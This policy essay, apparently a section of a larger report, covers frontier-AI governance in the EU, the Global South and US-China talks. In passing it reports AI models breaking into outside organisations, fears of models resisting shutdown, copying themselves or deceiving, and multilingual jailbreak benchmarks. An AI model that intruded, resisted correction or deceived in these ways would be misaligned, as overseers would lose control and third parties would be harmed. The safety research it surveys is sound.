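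The alternative explanation is that the EU was applying its usual approach to product law, which makes the party best able to fix a danger responsible for it. Lawmakers had to extend that principle once companies began to build thousands of products on a few models. Slovenia and France had raised the issue before ChatGPT existed, and the Council had agreed to some duties months before the pause letter. Benifei, who led for Parliament, said openly that extinction was not the point.

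The dates fit the second account better on why the Act covers general-purpose models at all. Lawmakers were already moving towards covering them, and ChatGPT would have made it very hard to leave them out even if the Future of Life Institute had never worked on the Act. Uuk and Mazzini disagree about whether the result was good, but both describe ChatGPT as the event that forced lawmakers to address the question.

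The systemic-risk tier is harder to attribute to product-safety law. Parliament's June 2023 text covered foundation models as a class and ranked them by type, with extra duties for those that generate content. A tier based on extreme capability entered the talks in the autumn, when Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. Biden's order, with its computation threshold, came out less than six weeks before the deal, and the wording about control came from the Bletchley summit. Product-safety law could have produced a tier for the most widely used models, because a fault in them would affect the most people, but it would not obviously have produced a tier based on training computation or a preamble that mentions models copying themselves.

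Microsoft's support for a narrow tier complicates this, as does the lack of a public record of who proposed each phrase in the secret negotiations. A researcher with the successive drafts of recital 110 could probably determine how its wording got there. The Code is easier to judge because it names its drafters. With different chairs, developers would still have had to assess systemic risks, but loss of control might have been one example in a long list instead of one of four risks that every frontier developer has to assess.

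## Does the concern fit the Global South?

Peru, Brazil, Chile and several of their neighbours have modelled AI laws or bills on the EU's AI Act, but without its rules for the most capable models. Their legislators may have missed the most important part, or they may have sensibly decided that countries with overstretched regulators and no frontier developers have more urgent problems. People who work on AI in Africa and India disagree about whether catastrophic risk should be a priority there. "Global South" here covers most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but not China or Singapore.

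### The displacement objection

Critics argue that concern about catastrophic AI displaces work on the harm AI is already doing. They reason that attention, money and expertise are limited, and that work on catastrophic risk takes a share that would otherwise go to current harms. If both claims are true, some harms in Africa, Asia and Latin America go unaddressed as a result.

Few people in this debate deny the harms. Orembo describes credit-scoring software that shuts informal workers out of loans, and automated welfare systems that offer no appeal. The UN's scientific panel has highlighted machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Orembo also argues that safety rules written in rich countries assume working courts, a free press and regulators with real powers. A transparency report achieves little if nobody can act on it, so even an excellent rule for frontier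 AI might do little in a country without these institutions, whether or not it displaced other priorities.

The first premise is easy to accept, especially for expertise. Okolo (2025) reports in *A new writing series* that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences. A ministry with only two officials who understand AI cannot easily assign one of them to study models that copy themselves.

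The second premise has less support. Okolo writes that safety discussions have focused disproportionately on speculative existential risks and paid too little attention to present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy parties in the North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Both complaints describe an imbalance, which could exist even if work on existential risks had taken nothing away from work on present harms.

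*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the causal steps in one version of the objection, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from current harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. More investment also need not reduce attention to current harms, since companies worry about the damage these do to their brands. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

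The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

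Five headlines are a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and none of the participants lived in the Global South. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise or regulatory attention.

The evidence about institutions gives the objection only limited support. Groups that work on nearer harms often have different backers. The Global Center on AI Governance, which researches responsible AI in Africa and elsewhere, names Google, Meta, the Gates Foundation and the German development agency GIZ among its partners. None of these is a main funder of work on catastrophic AI. The clearest case of displacement in Latin America was at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, where funders secured the AI work while the food programme needed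 an emergency appeal. But the food programme also dealt with a catastrophic risk, rather than a nearer harm such as unfair software.

African governments were doing little AI safety work of any kind that the frontier agenda could have displaced. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that only 26.8% of the states they measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. The frontier agenda may still have kept new work from starting. At the international summits, however, access and growth have replaced catastrophic risk as the focus since 2025.

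The objection is most convincing when applied to testing. Safety institutes have few evaluators, so testing for deception leaves them less time to test medical translations. A researcher could look for displacement beyond testing by tracking the budget of one funder or ministry from before 2023 onward.

### The case for caring about highly capable AI

A group led by two African lawyers reached the opposite conclusion from many of the same facts. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, consider systems that could match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks within five to ten years. They argue that such systems would do disproportionate damage in countries with weak institutions, and they describe six ways this could happen:

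- **Lost livelihoods.** Many poorer countries compete on cheap labour. If AI can do call-centre and IT work, foreign companies may bring it home, and robots could later do the same to manufacturing.
- **Worse wars.** Militias would not have to build AI weapons themselves, because foreign patrons and smugglers could supply them, as they already do with drones.
- **Lasting dictatorship.** An AI enforcer would be less likely than a soldier to disobey an order out of conscience, and courts and data protection laws are often too weak to restrain a government that uses one.
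- **Manipulation.** One international study found more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries.
- **Cultural subordination.** Developers train models mostly on Western material and correct them according to human preferences that carry their own cultural bias.
- **Mass death.** Human raters sometimes reward the wrong behaviour during training, which could teach a capable system harmful goals. It might then resist correction, as Bostrom feared, and in the worst case cause human extinction.

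Abungu and colleagues add that it would be particularly unjust for people in the Global South to die because of a technology that mainly benefits the North. They also note that many communities in the South have traditions of caring for future generations, so concern about extinction need not be foreign to them.

Abungu and colleagues advise governments in the Global South to act now because these countries could do little later. Users can get round a national block with a virtual private network, the data centres may be abroad, and regulators lack experts and money. They want governments to appoint study groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states while the systems are still in development.

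This answers the displacement objection well, because it treats weak courts and regulators as a reason to worry more about frontier AI. The plan is weaker on leverage. It recommends pulling "the levers available", but a coalition of countries with few chips and no frontier companies may not have many. The first five dangers don't require anyone to lose control of an AI, so a reader could accept those and still doubt the sixth.

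Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, the Kenyan group that received American philanthropic money in 2025. It runs seminars and fellowships for Africans starting careers in AI safety. Abungu was a doctoral student at Cambridge, affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the carrier account fits this case well. In South Africa, AI Safety Cape Town was running fellowships, workshops and regular meetups by early 2025. A year later, AI Safety South Africa was training people locally and researching how to evaluate models. An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, reported that people on a local AI governance course kept asking why nobody had brought them these ideas before.

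Contact with Cambridge does not explain all the interest. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a September 2025 webinar at which Darlington Akogo, of the company minoHealth AI, presented his own research on biological risk. He had prompted an AI agent, Moremi Bio, to design toxic substances without safeguards in place, and the results alarmed him. "I don't think we are taking this seriously enough," he told the audience. Another speaker, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, where Orembo also works, said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", but he agreed with Akogo that the danger was too serious for anyone to neglect.

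The two sides are closer than the displacement objection suggests. Timcke and Abungu are both co-authors of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which defines the field broadly enough to include existential, ethical and environmental risks. A broad definition keeps such a coalition together but makes it harder to tell which danger a new "safety" project addresses.

### Dependency, language and sovereignty

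One way to tell whether a local version of the concern keeps the original one is to ask whether the problem would remain if the country owned the AI system. Local ownership could solve a problem of foreign domination, but an uncontrollable system would be as dangerous in Nairobi as in San Francisco.

The most promising local version of the concern builds on "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of control that Jan Kulveit's group in Prague described. A Brazilian researcher argued in 2026 that Latin Americans would recognise this process because they have long worried about economic dependency and the loss of sovereign decision-making. This version keeps the original concern, since people still end up unable to steer their own societies. But dependency shifts a country's power to someone abroad, whereas gradual disempowerment could take power from people everywhere, including the owners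 of the AI companies. A Chilean or Brazilian AI model would therefore help with dependency but might do nothing about disempowerment.

Language is a more practical starting point. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests in seven African languages as reliably as in English. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts and adapted some to local places and institutions. The averages below leave out isiXhosa because some results were missing.

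| Response to a harmful request | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Gave harmful help | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Did neither, often by missing the point | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell sharply, but harmful answers barely increased on average. In most of the additional failures, the model seems not to have understood the request. A model that learns better Amharic may begin to give the harmful answers it previously could not. Newer models usually did better on both counts. The automated judge agreed with native speakers on about 80% of responses in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, so a laboratory that relied on it could misjudge its own safeguards.

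This work keeps part of the original concern. If a model will explain in Yoruba, but not in English, how to make a weapon, anyone with translation software can get the instructions. That gap is a global misuse problem, though it has little to do with loss of control. Clinic software that misunderstands a patient is a serious problem, but not a catastrophic one.

MiJaBench, the best-known Brazilian safety benchmark, measures how well models resist producing hate speech, rather than catastrophic risk. For *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), Brito, Rios and colleagues at the Federal University of Goiás wrote 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese that try to trick a model into producing hate speech about one of 16 groups. They tested the prompts on 14 models. The share of attacks that a model resisted varied by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. Larger models resisted more attacks overall,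 but their resistance varied more between groups. The largest Qwen model tested resisted 31% of attacks on Black people but only 7% or 8% of those on people with mental or physical disabilities.

In MiJaBench, the gaps in protection between groups were smaller in Portuguese than in English. Models protected Black people 12.3 points better than their average in English and 4.9 points better in Portuguese. The benchmark does not show that safeguards fail in Portuguese, and the models it tested, which include GPT-4o mini, are now old.

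The most useful result for AI safety in general came when Brito and colleagues retrained a small model to refuse attacks on groups other than Native Americans. The retrained model also resisted 73% of attacks on Native Americans, up from 32%. The original model had apparently learned to protect particular groups, and the retraining gave it something closer to a general rule. Developers face the same problem when they want a model to refuse dangerous requests that nobody thought to include in its training. The method could help with catastrophic misuse, although the harm in this benchmark is discrimination.

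Arguments about sovereignty are the furthest from the original concern about catastrophic AI. Segun and colleagues argue that Africa's colonial history gives it strong reason to want control over its own technology, and they cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, went further at a roundtable in New Delhi in February 2026, in which AI Safety South Africa took part. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that Thigo wanted some scientists to study rogue AI, but said the real existential threats to Africa were the immediate threats to democracy, social harmony and human agency. He also used the word "existential" for systems built without African knowledge and culture.

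These political concerns are serious, but they share only their vocabulary with concern about catastrophic risk. Most would disappear if African institutions owned the models and built them for African users, but the danger of an AI resisting shutdown would remain. Sovereignty would keep more of the original concern if governments used it to acquire their own evaluators, who could check foreign models for deception as well as poor Swahili. Segun and colleagues propose an African safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages, which could be a start.

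### What governments have adopted

Kenya is the only Global South member of the international network of safety institutes, as Thigo noted in February 2026. It joined without a dedicated institute, and Segun and colleagues found none anywhere in Africa in August 2025. Kenya's Communications Authority supervises new AI applications in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out products under official observation. According to Orembo, the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier models. It can therefore join discussions about how to test such models, but it can't yet do much of the testing.

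India has more technical capacity. Its safety institute was the first in what Okolo calls the Global Majority, but it was still outside the international network in July 2026. Abhishek Singh of the government's India AI Mission acknowledges that frontier models pose risks, but wants tools to measure those risks in a country with 22 official languages.

That priority shaped the pledge India obtained from AI companies at the New Delhi summit. The companies agreed to share data on how people use AI and to develop multilingual tests, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, like the Seoul pledge, but it does not deal with catastrophe. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, told the same session that for companies "there is no penalty of not being safe".

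The session launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which belongs to civil society and universities rather than governments. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance and the Brazilian institute ITS Rio. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, called the plan "field building", the same term the anglophone network uses. The five opening projects cover multilingual tests, gender-related harms, government procurement, evaluation methods and health information systems, but none concerns loss of control. One speaker explained that the health work matters because, in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss an emergency.

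In May 2026, the network announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which it hopes to publish before the 2027 summit in Geneva. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) says the report will examine the harms that arise when people use AI in particular settings and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. Aneja also attended a research exchange on AI safety in Singapore that month, whose steering committee included leaders of China's safety association. The network therefore has access to people who study loss of control but has so far chosen other priorities, which counts against the idea that it had not heard of the problem.

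Latin American governments have adopted even less of the concern. The Brazilian researcher who drew the comparison with dependency also reviewed AI laws and bills in Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia. These laws and bills follow the EU in sorting uses of AI by risk and banning the riskiest, but none has a computation threshold, a provision on loss of control or a category for models with dangerous capabilities. A Peruvian law and a 2025 regulation are the first binding general AI rules in force in the region. No Latin American government runs a safety institute. ITS Rio and another Brazilian think tank, CEBRI, have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute", but it has no mandate or budget.

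Timing may explain part of the omission. Brazil's bill dates from 2023, and the EU agreed on its frontier rules only in December of that year. American developers would also find it harder to leave the European market than Brazil's. That difference matters more than the lack of local frontier developers, because the EU's rules mostly bind American companies.

Brazil's bill comes closest to covering frontier AI. It mentions general-purpose models and systemic risk, requires reports of serious incidents and bans autonomous weapons. The Senate has passed it, but the Chamber of Deputies keeps postponing its vote. In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, Congress put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso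 adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still before the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The delay gives deputies time to add duties for frontier developers, and the models that broke into outside systems that summer gave them a reason to do so. With more than 200 million people, Brazil has some market power to enforce such duties, though much less than the EU.

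## Does shared concern make international agreement easier?

Most of the companies that could build a dangerously capable AI are American or Chinese, so an agreement that left out either country would do little to restrain those companies. In 2026 the two governments began talking officially about AI again, after a two-year gap.

The case for expecting two countries to reach an agreement rests on four claims. The first is that leaders in both countries recognise the same danger, which gives them a reason to negotiate. The second is that they describe it in compatible terms, so they can write down what they want to prevent. The third is that each government can bind its own developers, which makes its promise worth having. The fourth is that each can check what the other does, so neither has to rely on trust. The spread of concern about catastrophic AI helps with the first two, but it does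 not by itself give a government power over its companies or a way to inspect a rival's laboratories.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not put a second round on the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi revived the talks in May 2026 and met twice more by the end of November.

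| Meeting | Result on AI | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start government talks | Agenda and participants |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting serious incidents | What counts as serious, and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to the American side | How either country would check |

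The incident channel is the most practical of these results. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to it and to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese bank, a prompt warning might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

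Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, also expects the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The two sides describe the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue,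 which the White House had said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The talks went ahead anyway, so competition over hardware evidently does not prevent the two governments from discussing safety, though so far they have agreed only to things that require little of them.

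### Do they fear the same thing?

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said China and the United States had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control. Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. In Xinhua's Chinese paraphrase of their private conversation, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the countries should cooperate on it. In Shenzhen two months later, Trump again rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

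The governments agree most readily about misuse. In May, Bessent said he wanted a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". According to the Fudan analysis, this turns the talks towards terrorists and criminals and away from limits on the two states. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in London a month earlier had also put misuse first.

There is less agreement about loss of control. Bessent speaks of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". In May, Chinese experts quoted in Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, warned that losing control of AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead an effective global response. But a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that, at least before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, Beijing had put the subject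 on its agenda without settling on a position.

Even when the United States and China fear the same event, each expects the other to cause it. Bessent calls the Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Communist Party worries less about its own laboratories, which it thinks it can manage, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Security minister Chen Yixin puts political security first on his list of AI risks, but Washington does not wish to protect it. Fear of a rival's accident can lead two governments to negotiate, but each wants the other's companies restrained.

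The US and China have converged on vocabulary faster than on what the words mean. In September the two governments agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he had discussed superintelligence with Xi in Shenzhen but did not define it. The term "loss of control" is no clearer, since Chinese writers use it in many senses, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted.

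Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television asked the Americans to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", in a post that many observers read as setting out Beijing's conditions. This is the hardest problem of definition, and there is no agreed way to solve it. Washington defends its chip restrictions as a security measure, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. A powerful Chinese open-weight model is an export that China is proud of, but it may also help a hacker in a third country.

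Some analysts think the leaders can leave this unresolved for now. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). They have arguably done so. That lets officials meet, but they will still need a definition before they can decide which incidents to report.

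### Could either side keep a promise, or check one?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in the US and Chinese governments. The agencies with the power to act know less about testing frontier models than the specialists, who cannot stop a release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise but depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In China, several ministries and the safety association work on the issue, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

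This helps to explain why the Geneva channel ended. Diplomats and White House generalists ran it, so no technical agency had a reason to continue it when the administration changed. The same could happen to the present dialogue, which depends heavily on Bessent. His department has little experience of AI, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September session as part of trade consultations.

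But a shortage of suitable offices can't be the whole explanation, because the US government acted quickly when it was alarmed. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. The testing scheme that Trump ordered in June is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress describes it as a secret licensing system in practice. Chinese regulators have likewise had no trouble making companies obey rules on political content. Both governments could quickly restrain a developer, but neither has promised the other that it will. The American scheme also exempts Chinese models with open weights, so the two countries' developers are treated differently even within the United States.

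Checking compliance is harder. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but an outsider cannot see whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval, and one update could remove that requirement. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI therefore depends on trust. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics say Beijing has a long record of misleading others in arms control and military communication, and Chinese officials could point out that American commitments often end when the administration changes.

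Civilian models are easier to check, but mainly the Chinese ones. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so British or American evaluators can test those models without permission. Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the leading American models, because their weights are secret and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access from China. The other condition in the state television post was that the United States first show that its rules bind its own companies, with third-party audits. This imbalance makes that condition more reasonable than the post's tone suggests. An Illinois law will require such audits from 2028.

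Even a fair exchange of tests would miss the systems that matter most for loss of control. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026 were internal. To check a rival's internal models, a country would need access to the rival's laboratories or a reliable way to monitor their computers, and the 2026 talks have produced neither.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

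In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories fear that it could make AI systems more capable faster than anyone can learn to control them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, whose number later passed 1,300.

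The letter asks for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasises that it does not call for a pause. The letter does not define those means. At a minimum, governments would need a measure of how much research AI is doing, a threshold for acting, and a way to detect a company that continued in secret.

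The signatories turned to government because, in their view, no company can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A company may lose little by promising to slow down once everyone else does, but in September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and Altman said that OpenAI was also holding back, without any agreement with China. So companies have a little more freedom to slow down alone than the letter implies, at least for a while.

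The clearest Chinese reactions came in September, in response to an essay by Amodei that took up the letter's phrase. He wrote that pacing the whole world "will require cooperation with China". He also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions. The foreign ministry attacked the essay, as did the state-run *Global Times*, which called it a "Cold War playbook". Because the plan would have preserved an American lead, these reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a proposal that treated both countries alike.

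There are a few signs that it might listen. The state television post floated "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. An article from Tsinghua University reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie of Z.ai have recently stressed safety evaluation when discussing AGI in public. That is still some way from endorsing a slowdown. Other Chinese experts ask why Washington presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it has no basic federal law on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

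### How the same belief can feed a race

People who worry about catastrophic AI usually also believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful. A government can accept that belief while ignoring the danger, which gives it a new reason to develop AI quickly.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a government is deciding whether to break an agreed slowdown that its rival would keep. It values the slowdown at R and winning the race at W, counts a catastrophe as a loss of C, and thinks racing would cause one with probability p. Racing looks better whenever

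p < (W − R) / (W + C).

With R at 6, W at 10 and C at 100, the government will race only if it puts the risk below about 4%. If someone then convinces it that AI is far more powerful than it had thought, and W rises to 50, it will race at any risk below about 29%. The figures are arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. A warning about AI's power encourages restraint only if it raises the perceived danger enough to outweigh the bigger prize. If the government expects its rival to cheat, the slowdown is worth less and racing becomes even more tempting.

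American officials often reason this way in public. Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Bessent dismissed a pause that month, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly in global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

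Bessent has also said that the United States can hold talks with China because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East objects that this makes cooperation depend on a lead that may not last. On one benchmark, the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. If the United States will negotiate only while it leads, a strong new Chinese model could end the talks just as both countries' systems become more dangerous.

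Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations draws the opposite lesson in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on safety, and that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on chips will change its mind. Pressure has brought governments to agreements before, but it also reinforces the Chinese suspicion that safety is an excuse for containment. The leverage may also be shrinking. By Bessent's own account, China has ordered few of the chips it can still buy because it is building its own.

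Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, notes that American laboratories cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although the strongest pressure seems to come from their competition with each other. If that is right, American rules that applied to all of these laboratories could remove much of the pressure without China's agreement.

### Routes beyond the two powers

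Other governments and scientists have started initiatives without waiting for the United States and China. The dialogue between those two countries is separate from these initiatives and from the summits that began at Bletchley.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it can do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including China and the United States | Set research priorities | Second edition published |
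| Global Call for AI Red Lines | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations at its launch | Ask governments for prohibitions | Its deadline is the end of the month |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Report evidence without recommending policies | First report presented in July |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states | Discuss | Met in Geneva in July; next in New York in 2027 |
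| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | Organise cooperation; no announced powers over developers | Launched in Shanghai in July |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, if they agree | State common principles | A British proposal |

The Singapore Consensus, first published in May 2025, looks for research that rivals would gain from sharing. Competing aircraft makers exchange safety information because a crash frightens every airline's passengers, and rivals in AI could similarly benefit from sharing methods for testing or controlling it. The Center for American Progress wants the American and Chinese governments to publish such research. It thinks American laboratories might publish theirs even if China did not, because doing so would make Chinese models safer too. But a method for making an agent obey also makes it a better product, so companies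 may keep the best methods to themselves.

In September 2025, supporters of the red lines call asked governments to reach an agreement, with real enforcement, by the end of 2026 on what AI must never be allowed to do, such as control nuclear weapons or copy itself without human approval. With less than four weeks left, governments have adopted no such agreement. The closest is the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, which has two parties and no enforcement.

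The UN bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025 include nearly every country but cannot require anything of a developer. China has supported the idea of a UN institution to govern AI since 2023, according to MIRI, and a World Internet Conference report in late 2025 proposed managing frontier risks through the UN, according to Concordia AI. Working through the UN gives countries without frontier companies a voice. But a UN agency could inspect laboratories in California only if the US government let it, and Trump has rejected global regulation.

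China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. At its launch, Xi promoted openness, which most listeners took to mean freely available Chinese models, and then called for AI to stay under human control. The Center for American Progress describes the organisation as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Many countries want affordable technology more than safety rules, so the organisation could spread concern about human control of AI to governments that would not otherwise have sought it. It could equally become one of two blocs whose members get their models and their ideas of safety from different patrons.

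Britain's plan would involve a more useful group of countries, since the G20 includes the United States, China and the EU. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published a speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham proposed using Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would go well beyond what governments signed in New Delhi. However, Burnham has no text yet, and he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Britain would be more persuasive in asking other countries to accept independent checks if it already required them at home.

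### A treaty or parallel rules?

The Carnegie Endowment published an article in May supporting official talks, arguing that someone can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm wherever its developer is based. Carnegie researchers have also proposed an alternative to a formal treaty, in which American and Chinese experts would build a shared technical understanding of the risks and each government would then write rules for its own companies. Neither government would have to sign a joint limit or open its laboratories to the other.

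China's safety framework and the EU's code of practice both already cover models that deceive people or resist shutdown. Nobody negotiated this overlap, but the officials and experts who wrote the two texts had access to much the same research and read about the same incidents. The overlap is the best evidence that the spread of concern has made coordination easier, because governments that test for the same behaviour can compare results without signing an agreement.

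Parallel rules work when a precaution is worth taking whatever the other country does. One example is stopping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The Asia Society's paper suggests that nuclear, biological and similar dangers may be the most manageable subject for an early technical exchange, since neither government wants these capabilities to spread. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in secret since 2024, so at least the American side has people who know how to run such tests.

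The approach fails when a precaution is worth taking only if the other side takes it too. Pacing is the obvious case, because a country that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages and may fall behind its rival. Shared understanding would not solve this, because two governments could fully agree about the danger and still each wait for the other to move. They would need mutual commitments and a way to check them that does not yet exist. The United States would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to join a treaty.

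Shared concern makes some agreements easier, mostly those that commit governments to what they already had reason to do. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Naming the officials responsible for the incident channel would be a modest result, but either side could test the channel by phone.
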